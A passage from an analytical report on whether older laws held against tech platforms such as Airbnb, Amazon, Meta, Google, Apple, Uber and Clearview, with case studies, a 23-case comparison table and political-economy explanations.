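The effect on rents, one of the main arguments for Local Law 18, is much less clear. Asking rents in New York continued to rise after September 2023. Airbnb cites this as proof that the law failed, but rents might have risen faster without it. The roughly 19,000 listings that disappeared equal less than 1% of the city's about 2.3 million rental homes, but more than half of the 33,000 that were vacant and available when the city surveyed them in 2023. Many of the listings were spare rooms or homes whose owners were away, so the law could have added far fewer than 19,000 homes to the city's housing supply.

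The economists Barron, Kung and Proserpio estimated from US data for 2012 to 2016 that 1% more Airbnb listings raised rents by about 0.018%. Applying that estimate to New York's 85% fall in listings gives a rent reduction of about 1.5%, or roughly $50 a month on a $3,500 apartment. This is only a rough guide, because New York's fall was far larger than the changes they studied. A reduction of that size would matter to tenants but would be hard to detect, because rents move by more than that every year for other reasons.

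### Sales tax on online shopping

Most US states charge sales tax, which sellers add to the bill and pass on to the state. In *Quill v. North Dakota* (1992), a case about a mail-order company, the Supreme Court held that a state could not make a seller collect the tax unless the seller had a physical presence there, such as a shop or warehouse. Customers still owed the tax and were supposed to declare it themselves, but hardly anyone did.

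Amazon took advantage of this for years by keeping its warehouses out of many populous states or arguing that they belonged to a separate company. When California passed a law in 2011 to make Amazon collect sales tax, the company began gathering signatures for a referendum to overturn it. Amazon then dropped the referendum and promised to create jobs in the state in exchange for a year's delay. Texas gave up a claim for $269 million in back taxes when Amazon agreed to collect the tax from 2012 and invest there. The law was only part of the reason Amazon gave in, because by then it wanted warehouses near its customers to deliver faster, and those would have made it liable anyway.

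*Can Taxes Shape an Industry?* (Baugh, Ben-David and Park, 2018) used records of individual transactions and found that households reduced their Amazon purchases by 9.4% after Amazon started collecting sales tax in their states. The elasticity was between –1.2 and –1.4, meaning that a 1% rise in price reduced purchases by 1.2% to 1.4%. Large purchases fell by 29.1%, with an elasticity of –3.9, and there was some evidence that customers bought electronics from competitors instead. The results suggest that uncollected tax had been a substantial advantage for Amazon, especially on expensive goods, where it saved customers the most.

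By 2017 Amazon was collecting tax on its own goods in every state with a sales tax, but generally not on goods from independent sellers, who accounted for about half of the items sold on its site. In June 2018 the Supreme Court overruled *Quill* in *South Dakota v. Wayfair*, by five votes to four. South Dakota's law applied to any seller with more than $100,000 in sales or 200 transactions in the state each year, which left out most small sellers. States covered those sellers' goods by requiring marketplaces to collect the tax on everything sold through them, and by 2023 every state with a statewide sales tax had such a law. Sales tax now scores a 2 against the large marketplaces, because they still sell the same goods but charge the tax.

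### Why it helped to make one company responsible

The cost test shows how much the choice of defendant can matter. Suppose, using invented figures, that a guest pays $600 for an unlawful stay in New York, of which the host keeps $510 and the platform $90. If inspectors catch one stay in 500 and fine the host $5,000, the host's expected penalty is $10, so renting is well worth it. The platform risks $1,500 to earn $90, so it loses money if the city detects more than 6% of unlawful bookings. Detection is also much easier, because the city can compare one company's records with its own register instead of looking for thousands of apartments. The platform can also block a booking in advance, whereas an inspector usually arrives afterwards.

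Requiring platforms to enforce a rule works best when they can easily check compliance. A computer can look up a registration number or a tax rate in a fraction of a second. When compliance is harder to judge, platforms tend to block lawful activity too, as they do with copyright takedowns. Local Law 18 also shut out some hosts who might have qualified, because the city had not yet processed their applications.

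But AB5 also placed its duty on a few large companies, and they escaped it. Politics probably explains the difference. Uber's passengers vote where they ride, and California let the company put the question to them in a ballot measure. Most of Airbnb's guests in New York City were visitors who could not vote there, while the city's hotel workers and tenants could. Amazon was already collecting sales tax on its own goods by the time of *Wayfair*, so it had little reason to defend an exemption that mainly helped its competitors.

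## Privacy and competition law

New York City's rental law worked because the city could hold Airbnb itself responsible. Privacy law shows that a law's effect also depends heavily on who can bring a case. During the 2010s, three sets of rules with different enforcers covered Facebook's handling of personal data. A federal agency policed deception in the United States, national regulators shared enforcement in Europe, and in Illinois anyone whose face Facebook had scanned could sue.

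### The Federal Trade Commission and Facebook

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) acts against unfair and deceptive business practices under a statute first passed in 1914. The FTC generally can't fine a company for a first deception. Instead, it negotiates an order and can seek penalties if the company later breaks that order. Facebook accepted such an order in November 2011 to settle charges that it had promised people privacy and then shared or published their information. The order became final in August 2012 and carried no fine.

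At the time, an app that one person installed could also collect data about that person's friends. According to the FTC (2019), Facebook removed a notice about this from its main privacy page four months after the order became final. Some apps were still receiving friends' data in June 2018, four years after Facebook had said it would end the practice. The developer of one app, a personality quiz, gathered data on up to 87 million people and passed it to Cambridge Analytica.

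In July 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion for breaking an earlier Federal Trade Commission (FTC) privacy order. The penalty was almost 20 times the largest earlier privacy penalty anywhere, and about 9% of Facebook's 2018 revenue. A new 20-year order requires Facebook to review the privacy risks of every new product. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, must certify compliance every quarter and can face criminal penalties for a false certificate. MPR News (2019) reported that some experts had expected the FTC to fine him personally or limit his authority. Two of the five commissioners voted against the settlement, partly because it did not change Facebook's advertising business.

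In 2023 the FTC accused the company, now called Meta, of breaking the second order as well. An independent assessor had found gaps in its privacy programme, and some developers could still access data until mid-2020, although Facebook had promised in 2018 to cut off that access. The agency proposed to stop Meta from making money from the data of anyone under 18, and from launching new products until the assessor was satisfied. Meta disputes the agency's power to rewrite the order, and an appeals court revived its challenge in May 2025 (Bloomberg Law, *Court Revives Facebook Challenge to FTC Settlement Revision*, 2025). In late 2026 Meta was still arguing that a federal court, not the FTC, controls the settlement (Law360, *Meta Says DC Fed. Court Has Oversight Of FTC Settlement*).

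The first order scores 0 on the sharing of friends' data until 2019, when the penalty raised its score to 1. Facebook cut off the apps only after newspapers exposed Cambridge Analytica in March 2018, so the scandal probably did more than the order to end the sharing. The second order's narrower bans may have worked better. One forbids Facebook to target advertisements using phone numbers that people gave for security, and the FTC did not include a breach of that ban in its 2023 accusations.

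### Europe's data protection regulation

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, requires a company to have a legal ground, such as consent, for each use of personal data. Regulators can fine a company up to 4% of its worldwide annual revenue. The regulator in the country where a company has its main European office leads the investigation and drafts a decision. Regulators in other countries can object, and a board of all the national regulators settles the dispute. Ireland's regulator leads for most of the large American platforms, and it has collected little of the money it has imposed in fines.

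A dispute over Meta's advertising shows how slow enforcement of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) can be. On the day the GDPR took effect in May 2018, the Austrian privacy group noyb complained that Facebook and Instagram made people accept targeted advertising as a condition of using them. In a 2021 draft decision, Ireland's data protection regulator accepted Meta's argument that such advertising was part of its contract with users. Other European regulators objected, the European Data Protection Board overruled the Irish regulator, and in January 2023 the Irish regulator fined Meta €390 million.

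Meta then claimed a different legal ground, its own "legitimate interest" in targeting. Norway's regulator banned targeting on that ground in July, and the board extended the ban across Europe in October. In November 2023, five and a half years after the complaint, Meta began offering Europeans a choice between consenting to targeted advertising and paying a monthly fee. Meta had no commercial reason to offer that choice, so the regulation scores a 2 here, though a weak one because refusing targeting now costs users money.

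Ireland's largest fine, €1.2 billion against Meta in May 2023, had less effect. It came with an order to stop sending Europeans' data to the United States within about five months. Before the deadline, the European Commission approved a new arrangement with the US government that allowed such transfers, so Meta never had to stop.

Smaller companies reacted much faster. The economists Janssen, Kesler, Kummer and Waldfogel followed 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. They found that the GDPR drove out about a third of the available apps and that launches of new ones fell by half. Some of those apps may have been collecting data they shouldn't have, in which case removing them was partly the purpose of the law. In estimating the harm to users, the economists assumed that nobody can predict which small apps will become popular, so fewer launches mean fewer successes as well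 as fewer failures.

Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg studied the outside suppliers, such as advertising and analytics firms, whose software ran on more than 27,000 websites. In the week after the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect, sites used 15% fewer of these suppliers for European visitors. They tended to keep the biggest suppliers, so a standard measure of market concentration rose by 17%, and Google and Facebook gained share. Across all suppliers, both changes had faded by the end of 2018, but the regulation's effect persisted among advertising suppliers. Kollnig and colleagues compared nearly two million Android apps from before and after the GDPR and found little change in how many contained other companies' tracking software.

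Tracking may have rebounded because companies feared the 4% fines only until they saw how seldom regulators imposed them, or because sites had added consent banners and could lawfully bring the trackers back. The studies can't fully separate these explanations, but under either one the regulation scores nearer a 1 than a 2 for tracking in general.

A rule set by Apple did more to limit tracking than privacy law had. In April 2021 Apple began to require iPhone apps to ask permission before tracking people across other companies' apps and websites, which is close to what European law already required. Apple could enforce the rule by withholding the identifier that trackers relied on and removing apps that broke the rule. Meta told investors that the change would cost it about $10 billion in revenue in 2022, twice the FTC's penalty.

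### The Illinois biometric act

Illinois passed its Biometric Information Privacy Act in 2008, after a company that let shoppers pay by fingerprint went bankrupt and its customers' fingerprints looked likely to be sold. Under the act, a private company needs written consent before it collects a fingerprint or a scan of someone's face. Someone whose data is collected without consent can sue for $1,000 if the company was negligent, or $5,000 if it broke the law intentionally or recklessly. In 2019 the state's Supreme Court held that people could sue without showing any harm beyond the violation itself.

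In 2010, Facebook introduced Tag Suggestions, a feature that scanned photographs and proposed the names of the people in them. Illinois users sued in 2015. Facebook agreed to pay $550 million in January 2020, soon after the US Supreme Court declined to hear its appeal, and raised the offer to $650 million when the trial judge doubted that the first amount was enough. About 1.6 million people claimed, and most received between $345 and $400.

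The class had about 6.9 million members, so even the lower statutory sum would have totaled $6.9 billion. Facebook settled for about a tenth of that, but this was still roughly $94 per class member, compared with about $27 for each of its 185 million daily users in the United States and Canada under the FTC's $5 billion penalty.

Texas had a similar law by 2009, with penalties of up to $25,000 per violation, but only the state's attorney general can enforce it. The attorney general first used it against a company in February 2022, when Texas sued Meta. The state won $1.4 billion in 2024, more than the Illinois users did, but Meta had already ended Tag Suggestions by then.

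In November 2021 Facebook announced that it would shut down its face-recognition system worldwide and delete the face templates of more than a billion people. The Illinois act was only part of the reason. A court had approved the settlement that February, and new features would have exposed the company to new claims. But the act did not apply outside Illinois, and in 2019, the year the FTC's order imposed its own consent rule, Facebook had already made the system opt-in. The company was also facing criticism that autumn over leaked internal documents. Facebook cited public concern and unclear regulation.

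Comparisons between places give firmer evidence. In 2012, after the Irish regulator audited Facebook under an older data protection law, the company switched off Tag Suggestions in the European Union but kept it running in the United States. That law scores a 3, although the regulator could not then impose large fines. When Meta began testing face recognition again in late 2024, to catch scam advertisements that used celebrities' faces, it initially left out Illinois, Texas, Britain and the European Union. The Illinois act scores a 3 for those tests, as it does for Ring's doorbells.

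Clearview AI, a New York company, copied billions of photographs from websites and sold police forces and businesses a service that identified strangers from a picture. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) sued in Illinois in May 2020. Clearview had told another court that month that it was cancelling its private customers' accounts, and its 2022 settlement with the ACLU barred it from selling the database to most private companies nationwide. Clearview also agreed not to sell to Illinois police for five years. The act scores a 3 for its effect on private sales, but it did little to limit the collection of photographs. Clearview's database grew from about 3 billion images in early 2020 to more than 50 billion by 2024, and the company kept selling to police outside Illinois.

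Clearview could not afford to pay damages on the scale of Facebook's. A separate class action ended in 2025 with a 23% stake in the company for the people whose faces Clearview had scanned. The stake pays out only if Clearview does well enough for someone to buy it or its shares. Regulators in Italy, Greece, France and the Netherlands fined Clearview about €90 million in total, but it had no European office, denied that European law applied to it, and did not pay.

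Most suits under the act targeted employers whose staff clocked in by fingerprint. In 2023 the Illinois Supreme Court ruled 4–3 that every scan was a separate violation. White Castle, the hamburger chain being sued, estimated that it could owe 9,500 workers $17 billion. In August 2024 the legislature changed the rule to count repeated scans of one person by the same method as a single violation. For a worker who had scanned a finger twice each workday for five years, or about 2,500 times, the minimum claim fell from $2.5 million to $1,000. A company with millions of users still faces billions of dollars in claims, so the amendment helped employers far more than it would have helped Facebook.

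### Google's fines in Europe

Competition law forbids a dominant company from using its power to shut out rivals. The main American statute dates from 1890 and the European rule from 1957. A company that breaks the law can be fined for what it did. It can also be subject to a remedy, which either sets rules for its future conduct or makes it sell part of its business.

| Case | Complaint | Finding | Remedy | Appeals |
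|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Shopping (EU) | 2009 | June 2017, €2.42 billion fine | Equal treatment of rival shopping services, from September 2017 | Google lost the last one in September 2024 |
| Google Android (EU) | 2013 | July 2018, €4.34 billion fine | Unbundled apps from 2018, choice of search engine from 2019 | A court cut the fine to €4.125 billion in 2022, and Google appealed again |
| Google search (US) | October 2020 | August 2024, illegal monopoly | September 2025: no exclusive deals, some data sharing | Both sides are appealing |
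| Google advertising (US) | January 2023 | April 2025, illegal monopoly | September 2026: conduct rules for six years | Google is appealing |
| Meta (US) | December 2020 | November 2025, no monopoly | None | The FTC is appealing |
| *Epic v. Apple* (US) | August 2020 | September 2021, unfair practice under state law | Links to outside payment, free of Apple's fees since 2025 | Supreme Court argument due in January 2027 |

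In the Shopping case, a small British price-comparison site called Foundem complained that Google pushed such sites down its search results and put its own shopping service at the top. Google's remedy was to let rivals bid for places in its shopping box on the same terms as its own service. Rivals objected that the auction handed their profits to Google, and some of the bidders were advertising agencies that had set up bare comparison sites to qualify. The law scores a 2 because Google's results did change, but only after Foundem had closed its site in 2016, the year before the decision.

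The Android fine, then the Commission's largest ever on one company, equaled about two months of 2018 profits at Google's parent, Alphabet. The Commission objected that phone makers who wanted Google's app store also had to install its search app and browser. Google stopped tying them together, charged phone makers a fee for the store, and later showed new users a choice of search engines. It kept more than 90% of mobile searches in Europe. Decarolis, Li and Paternollo compared similar measures in several countries and found a very small effect on Google's share in Europe and a much larger one in Russia, where users already knew a strong local rival, Yandex.

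### The American cases

Google paid $26.3 billion in 2021, much of it to Apple, to be the default search engine on phones and browsers. Judge Amit Mehta ruled in 2024 that these deals unlawfully protected a monopoly. However, he did not make Google sell its Chrome browser, and he let it keep paying for default placement as long as the deals weren't exclusive. The states want an appeals court to ban the payments. Their brief, quoted in Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*, argues that without a ban Google remains "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct". Google wants the whole verdict reversed. Both sides asked for a hearing as early as December 9, 2026, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*.

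The advertising case concerned the software that sells ad space on websites. Publishers offered their space through a Google product, DFP, which Google had unlawfully tied to its own ad exchange, AdX. The government wanted Google to sell both, but Judge Leonie Brinkema refused to order this in September 2026. She thought a sale would be too complex, noted that no buyer had committed to one, and considered that AI might disrupt the market anyway (Montoya 2026, *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies*).

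A US court ordered Google to make its products work with competitors' and to stop steering advertisers' bids towards its own exchange. The Department of Justice (2026) called this "substantial relief". Montoya thinks that most of these terms were uncontroversial, and that Google had a history of replacing each practice its customers objected to with a new one. The rules last six years, although the government had asked for fifteen. Constantin (2026) reports in *A US court says Google keeps its ad exchange* that the European Commission has said only a sale of part of Google's services would fix the same conduct.

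The FTC may have lost its case against Meta because of delay. It sued in December 2020 over Facebook's purchases of Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014, neither of which it had opposed at the time. It had to prove that Meta was still a monopolist when the case was decided. Judge James Boasberg found in November 2025 that Meta was not, because it competes with YouTube and TikTok, as Bloomberg Law's *US FTC to Appeal Court Ruling on Meta Win in Monopoly Case* (2026) reports. An FTC spokesman replied that Meta's market power had been plain in 2020.

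Friends' posts now make up under 15% of Facebook's main feed and 5% of Instagram's, according to the Meta brief quoted in MediaPost's *Meta Fights FTC Bid To Revive Monopoly Charges* (2026). Judge Boasberg was not persuaded that the market was limited to sharing with friends, although one could object that a company with no serious rival for friends' posts can show fewer of them without losing users. Competition law has not constrained Meta's purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp, beyond the cost of litigation.

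Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'* counts that loss and the two Google rulings as three failures in three attempts by American enforcers to break up large technology companies. Even a successful break-up might have disappointed some supporters. *The Limits of Antimonopoly Law as a Solution* (Lakier, 2020) argues that a break-up would not directly change how platforms treat privacy or speech, because competition law addresses only the concentration of economic power. Selling access to users' data is so basic to these businesses that smaller successors might well do the same.

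Apple took up to 30% of what customers spent inside apps and barred developers from directing customers to cheaper ways to pay. Epic, which makes the game *Fortnite*, sued Apple in 2020. Epic lost its federal monopoly claims, but Judge Gonzalez Rogers found this ban unfair under California law and ordered Apple to allow links to outside payment.

The order took effect in January 2024. Apple allowed the links and charged developers 27% on most purchases made through them. Processing a card payment costs around 3%, so using a link saved a developer almost nothing, and the law scored only a 1. In April 2025 the judge held Apple in contempt and banned the fee altogether. An appeals court upheld the contempt finding but said Apple could charge some fee, and Apple has since proposed 15%, according to Law360's *Supreme Court's Apple App Store Pause Lifted After 24 Hours*.

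Apple argues that the 2021 order never mentioned commissions, so a court can't punish it for breaking the order's spirit. It also argues that one developer's suit should not have changed the rules for all developers, according to press reports collected in Tsai's *Apple Asks Supreme Court to Review Epic Ruling* (2026). Thirty-two states and the District of Columbia have backed Epic, according to Levytam's *32 States and D.C. Back Epic in Apple's Supreme Court Appeal* (2026). Indie Tooling's *Apple's link-out fee is at the Supreme Court. Run your numbers* (2026) reports that the Court will hear the case on January 11, 2027, and that for now Apple collects no fees on purchases made through links. The law currently scores a 2, but could drop back to a 1 if Apple wins.

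### Why Europe added the Digital Markets Act

In each European case, the Commission had to define a market, prove that Google dominated it, show that a particular practice harmed competition, and defend all of this in court. Almost eight years passed between Foundem's complaint and the first change to Google's results. The Digital Markets Act, whose duties have applied to the largest platforms since March 2024, removes most of those steps. The Commission designates a company as a "gatekeeper", based mainly on its size and number of users, and the act lists what gatekeepers must and must not do.

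Many of the duties in the EU's Digital Markets Act come from earlier disputes. A gatekeeper may not rank its own services above rivals' in search results, as Google did in the Shopping case. It must also let app developers tell customers about cheaper offers elsewhere, a right Epic had to sue for. Fines can reach 10% of worldwide revenue, or 20% for repeated breaches.

Like Europe's Article 17 on copyright, the Digital Markets Act is a new law aimed at platforms, so its results mainly show what older law had failed to do. Apple allowed rival app stores on iPhones in the European Union within days of the deadline but not in the United States, which supports a score of 2. It also attached new fees and conditions. In April 2025 the Commission fined Apple €500 million for restricting developers' messages to customers. It fined Meta €200 million for making users either pay or consent to its use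 of their personal data, without offering a free version that used less of it.

The act has drawbacks for European users. Meta launched its Threads app in the European Union five months later than in the United States, and Apple delayed several iPhone features there, citing the act. Apple may have exaggerated the difficulty of complying to put pressure on the Commission, but European users still had to wait longer for the features.

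### Do slow cases still deter?

Defenders of these cases argue that a company behaves more cautiously while it is under investigation, whatever the final judgment, and that its competitors take note. Apple's conduct provides some direct evidence. Three months after Epic sued, Apple announced it would halve its commission to 15% for developers earning under $1 million a year. Tim Cook, then its chief executive, testified that he mainly wanted to help small businesses during the pandemic, but that the lawsuits had been in the back of his mind. In the advertising case, the Department of Justice reports that Google's executives kept offering new concessions from the witness stand, and that Google improved its offer again after the remedies trial.

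The older examples are better known but harder to interpret. The US government sued IBM in January 1969 and dropped the case in 1982 without winning anything. Within months of the suit, IBM began to sell software separately from its computers, which helped an independent software industry to grow. Its managers had other reasons for the change, such as the rising cost of writing software that they gave away. Bill Gates said in 2019 that Microsoft would have beaten Google's Android in phones if the antitrust case against Microsoft had not distracted him. If he is right, the case had a large effect even though the government failed to break up the company, but Gates had a motive to blame the lawsuit for Microsoft's failure in phones.

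These examples show companies making minor concessions or, at most, slowing down. Google kept paying for default placement through nearly four years of litigation, and Apple responded to a court order with a 27% fee. There is even less evidence that slow cases deter other companies, because nobody can observe the deals and practices that a rival quietly abandoned.

Private damages may deter platforms more than public cases do. In November 2025 a Berlin court ordered Google to pay the price-comparison site Idealo about €465 million over the conduct in the Shopping case. Google said it would appeal. American antitrust law lets a successful plaintiff collect three times its loss. Website publishers are suing Google in New York over its advertising software and want to rely on the government's victory. They have urged the judge not to postpone their trial while Google appeals, according to Law360's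 *Daily Mail, Publishers Fight Google's 'Multi-Year Delay'*.

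## What the laws that held had in common

Google and Apple continued most of their practices while they litigated, but 23andMe had to withdraw its health reports thirteen days after an FDA order. All three faced older laws and could afford good lawyers. Seven features of the laws and the people enforcing them account for much of the difference between results like these.

- **Organised claimant:** an industry, a union, a class of plaintiffs or a public authority had the money and a reason to bring the case.
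- **One company liable:** a single company, with assets or a business to lose, answered for the violations.
- **High sum:** each violation could cost far more than the company gained from it.
- **Prior approval:** the activity was unlawful until an authority permitted it.
- **Intermediary:** a business that the lawbreaker depended on, such as a bank or a booking site, had to block the violation.
- **Cheap to detect:** an outsider could find violations without seeing the company's internal documents.
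- **No way out:** the company could not rely on an immunity, a broad defence, a base abroad or a quick change in the law.

### Twenty-three cases compared

In the table, Y means that a feature was present, ½ that it was partly present, and a dash that it was absent.

| Law and conduct | Grade | Organised claimant | One company liable | High sum | Prior approval | Intermediary | Cheap to detect | No way out |
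|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright: Napster and Grokster | 3 | Y | Y | Y | – | – | Y | ½ |
| Medical devices: 23andMe's risk reports | 3 | Y | Y | – | Y | – | Y | Y |
| Aviation: Flytenow | 3 | Y | – | – | Y | – | Y | Y |
| Securities: Telegram's currency | 3 | Y | Y | – | ½ | – | Y | Y |
| Trademark: counterfeit software | 3 | Y | – | – | – | Y | Y | ½ |
| German taxi law: UberPop | 3 | Y | Y | Y | Y | – | Y | Y |
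| Illinois biometric act: face recognition | 3 | Y | Y | Y | – | – | Y | Y |
| New York City rentals, since 2023 | 3 | Y | Y | Y | Y | Y | Y | Y |
| Copyright: YouTube and other large hosts | 2 | Y | Y | Y | – | Y | Y | ½ |
| Criminal law: Google's pharmacy ads | 2 | Y | Y | Y | – | Y | ½ | Y |
| UK employment law: Uber | 2 | Y | Y | – | – | – | ½ | Y |
| Sales tax since 2018: marketplaces | 2 | Y | Y | – | – | Y | Y | Y |
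| EU competition law: Google Shopping | 2 | Y | Y | ½ | – | – | ½ | Y |
| US taxi licensing: Uber | 1 | ½ | ½ | – | Y | – | Y | – |
| California employment law: Uber | 1 | Y | Y | ½ | – | – | ½ | – |
| New York City rentals, before 2023 | 1 | Y | – | ½ | – | – | – | Y |
| Gambling: PokerStars, 2006–2011 | 1 | Y | Y | Y | – | ½ | Y | – |
| Copyright: Google Books scanning | 1 | Y | Y | Y | – | – | Y | – |
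| Trademark: counterfeit drugs | 1 | ½ | – | – | – | Y | Y | ½ |
| US competition law: Meta's acquisitions | 1 | Y | Y | – | – | – | – | Y |
| FTC order of 2012: friends' data | 0, later 1 | ½ | Y | – | – | – | – | ½ |
| Copyright: access providers | 1, now 0 | Y | Y | Y | – | ½ | ½ | – |
| US defamation: users' posts | 0 | – | – | – | – | – | ½ | – |
| **Y among the 13 graded 2 or 3** | | 13 | 11 | 6 | 4 | 5 | 10 | 10 |
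| **Y among the 10 graded 0 or 1** | | 6 | 6 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 2 |

Every law that scored a 2 or 3 had an organised claimant. None of these laws gave the company a clear way to avoid it, while six of the ten weaker laws did. New York City's rental law has all seven features, but partly because the city wrote it for booking platforms after the older rule failed. It is therefore poor evidence about existing law in general.

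Pairs of similar cases are more informative than the totals. Uber faced similar licensing rules in Germany and the United States, and similar demands for drivers' rights in Britain and California. In both pairs, the law held only where nobody rewrote it in Uber's favour. Napster and Google Books both faced copyright owners who could seek statutory damages, but only Google had a good fair-use defence.

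A high sum per violation separates the two groups least. Cox faced enormous statutory damages and changed very little.

### Why small groups sue and large ones don't

*The Logic of Collective Action* (Olson, 1965) explains why some groups produce claimants and others don't. People who share an interest often fail to act on it, even when all of them would gain, because those who contribute nothing also benefit. If one record company forces YouTube to filter uploads, its rivals benefit too.

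Suppose, using invented figures, that stopping an unlawful practice is worth $90 million and a lawsuit costs $5 million. If three record companies share the benefit equally, each gains $30 million, so any one of them would sue even if the other two refused to pay. If nine million users share the benefit equally, each gains $10. No user would spend $5 million on a lawsuit to gain $10, and a user who gives $5 to a campaign can't expect the donation to affect the outcome.

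Olson gives three reasons why larger groups find it harder to act together. Each member gets a smaller share of the benefit, a few members are less likely to gain enough to pay for it themselves, and organising costs more. He calls a group "privileged" if at least one member would pay the whole cost alone, and "latent" if no member's contribution makes a noticeable difference to the others. A latent group acts only if something rewards or punishes its members individually. American doctors, for example, joined their medical association partly for its journal and its help with malpractice suits, and their dues also paid for lobbying.

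Copyright owners are close to the privileged end. *Copyright's Techno-Pessimist Creep* (Tang, 2021) describes their market as one of large, concentrated companies. Facebook users in Illinois were a latent group, and a class action solved their problem of organizing. It includes everyone affected unless they opt out, so nobody has to recruit them, and it gives one party, the lawyers, a large stake. In the Facebook case, the court awarded the lawyers $97.5 million. Few law firms would have taken the case without a high sum per violation.

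A public prosecutor is the other solution, because taxpayers must fund the office. But prosecutors choose their cases, and those in Texas did not use the state's biometric law against companies for more than a decade.

The theory also helps explain why platforms defend themselves so well. Olson calls a very large firm with its own political interest a "group of one", with nobody to recruit and no free riders. Uber could pay for its own lobbying in every American state, while taxi owners organised city by city.

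### Did lawmakers simply favour the internet?

*How Law Made Silicon Valley* (Chander 2014) argues that American judges and legislators chose to encourage internet companies. The first principle of a 1997 White House paper on electronic commerce was that the private sector should lead. Congress had already passed Section 230, and it added the copyright safe harbours in 1998. The Supreme Court struck down a ban on showing indecent material to minors online that would have made website operators check whatever their users posted. Chander calls the result a "cobbled industrial policy", because the branches of government arrived at it by correcting one another. In Japan, by contrast, Google and Yahoo worried that copyright law might make search engines illegal, so they kept their search servers outside the country.

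Official favour doesn't explain everything, because older law sometimes succeeded against American internet companies. Copyright claims brought down MP3.com, iCraveTV and Aimster as well as Napster and Grokster, and even Section 230 failed as a defence about a third of the time, according to a study that Chander cites.

Copyright was different largely because its owners fought to keep online services liable. In 1995 a White House task force called it premature to reduce the services' copyright liability, and the recording industry later told the Senate that it saw no need to give them special protection. People defamed by strangers had no such lobby, as Olson's theory would predict. Despite the copyright owners' lobbying, Tang reports, Congress rejected a proposal, backed by the songwriters' licensing body ASCAP, to make internet services buy licences for what their users posted.

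Chander's thesis therefore fits the table better than it first appears. It explains where some of the ways out that the table takes as given came from. It also implies that lawmakers can close them if they change their minds. Chander discloses that Google helped fund the research, but most of his evidence is statutes and judgments that anyone can check.

### Satisfied users

*Are We All Amazon Primed?* (Culpepper and Thelen 2019) focuses on the platforms' users. People depend on the largest platforms much as earlier generations depended on railways, but they also like these platforms. Politicians who threaten such a service expect trouble from voters, which may protect the company even without lobbying. In a 2018 survey cited in the paper, 56% of Americans thought that technology companies should restrict false information online, even if this limited freedom of information somewhat. Only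 39% thought that the government should.

The paper predicts that this protection will fail when an issue sets users against the company, or when it makes people think as citizens rather than customers. In Denmark, the argument over Uber was about unpaid tax. A trade union commissioned comic videos in which a woman in a nursing home points out to her son-in-law, who praises Uber, what tax pays for. The videos drew more than 2.4 million views in a country of 5.7 million people. In India, Facebook spent $45 million promoting a free but limited internet service and asked its users to write to the telecoms regulator. The regulator complained of an "orchestrated opinion poll" and ruled against the company in 2016.

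The theory works well for decisions by voters and legislators, such as Uber's victories in American states, though even there it has exceptions. Good Authority's *Uber wants to limit its drivers' rights in California* mentions that Google used its services to lobby Australians against a law that would make it pay for news. Parliament passed the law anyway in 2021. The beneficiaries were a few large publishers, which again fits Olson.

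Users' support did not help Napster in court or 23andMe at the FDA. Culpepper and Thelen anticipated this, and predicted that courts and competition authorities would be the biggest threats to platforms. They have been right about courts so far, but the competition cases in the table scored no higher than 2. Culpepper and Thelen also say that platforms are too new for a systematic test of their claims.

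### Free speech and the cost of obeying

Constitutional protection for speech explains a narrower set of failures. It helps explain why American defamation law scores 0, and Chander thinks a legal culture devoted to free speech led to much of the favour shown to internet companies. But it can't explain why taxi licensing failed, and a court rejected Flytenow's free-speech argument. A company can also waive the protection. In 2025 a federal appeals court provisionally blocked a California rule on showing like counts to minors. The legal publication Lawfare objects that the states then obtained much the same restriction from Meta through a settlement.

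Cost is harder to dismiss as an explanation. The laws that held may have been the ones that companies could afford to obey. Customers pay the sales tax that Amazon collects, unlicensed pharmacies were a tiny part of Google's advertising business, and Ring sells many doorbells in Illinois without face recognition. Several of the companies that lost a whole business, such as Napster and Flytenow, were small. Large companies gave up a side project or a service in one market, such as Telegram's currency or UberPop in Germany. Older law did not stop the main business of a large company in any of the 23 cases.

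Some large companies did change their main business. YouTube filters uploads and shares its advertising revenue, and Uber pays its British drivers a minimum wage while they are on a trip. Those changes were expensive, so low cost can't be the whole explanation for why laws held. But both cases score a 2, and no law in this record scores a 3 against the core business of a rich company.

### How far to trust the pattern

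A rule based on three of the seven features correctly sorts 22 of the 23 cases, with counterfeit drugs the only exception. Under this rule, a law holds only if it has, at least in part, an organised claimant, violations that are easy to detect and no way for platforms to avoid it. The fit is suspiciously good. There are 35 ways to choose three features out of seven, so one of them was likely to fit well by luck. Whoever filled in the table also knew how each case had ended, and may have been inclined to mark features as absent when a law had failed.

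The last column is partly circular, because sometimes a way out can be identified only after the law has failed. Section 230's breadth was clear by 1997, so anyone could have used it to predict later defamation cases. But nobody could be sure before March 2026 that the Supreme Court would rule for Cox. Predicting whether a law will hold therefore means judging whether an untested defence or a friendly legislature is available, and that judgment will often be a guess.

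There are also fewer independent cases than rows. Copyright accounts for four rows and Uber for another four. The effect of some laws depends on others. *Cox*, for example, weakened the copyright safe harbour's influence over access providers, though the statute didn't change. Several laws contributed to Facebook's decision to shut down face recognition, and nobody can say how much each one mattered.

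The features also affect one another. Organised copyright owners helped to keep copyright outside Section 230, so the feature in the first column may be a cause of the one in the last. Chander quotes a warning from the legal scholar Kevin Davis that a law may be unnecessary because something else has the same effect, or insufficient because it needs something else to work. A single feature can also be unnecessary or insufficient. Pressure on banks worked against counterfeit software even without one company to hold liable, while a high sum seems to have little effect without a claimant who can collect it.

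### A test on the states' cases against Meta

The table leaves out the states' cases over young users, so they can serve as a rough test of the checklist. In early 2021 it would have predicted failure, a score of 0 or 1, because the victims were millions of unorganised teenagers, Section 230 was an obstacle, and the evidence of what Meta knew was inside the company. But the settlement provisionally scores a 2.

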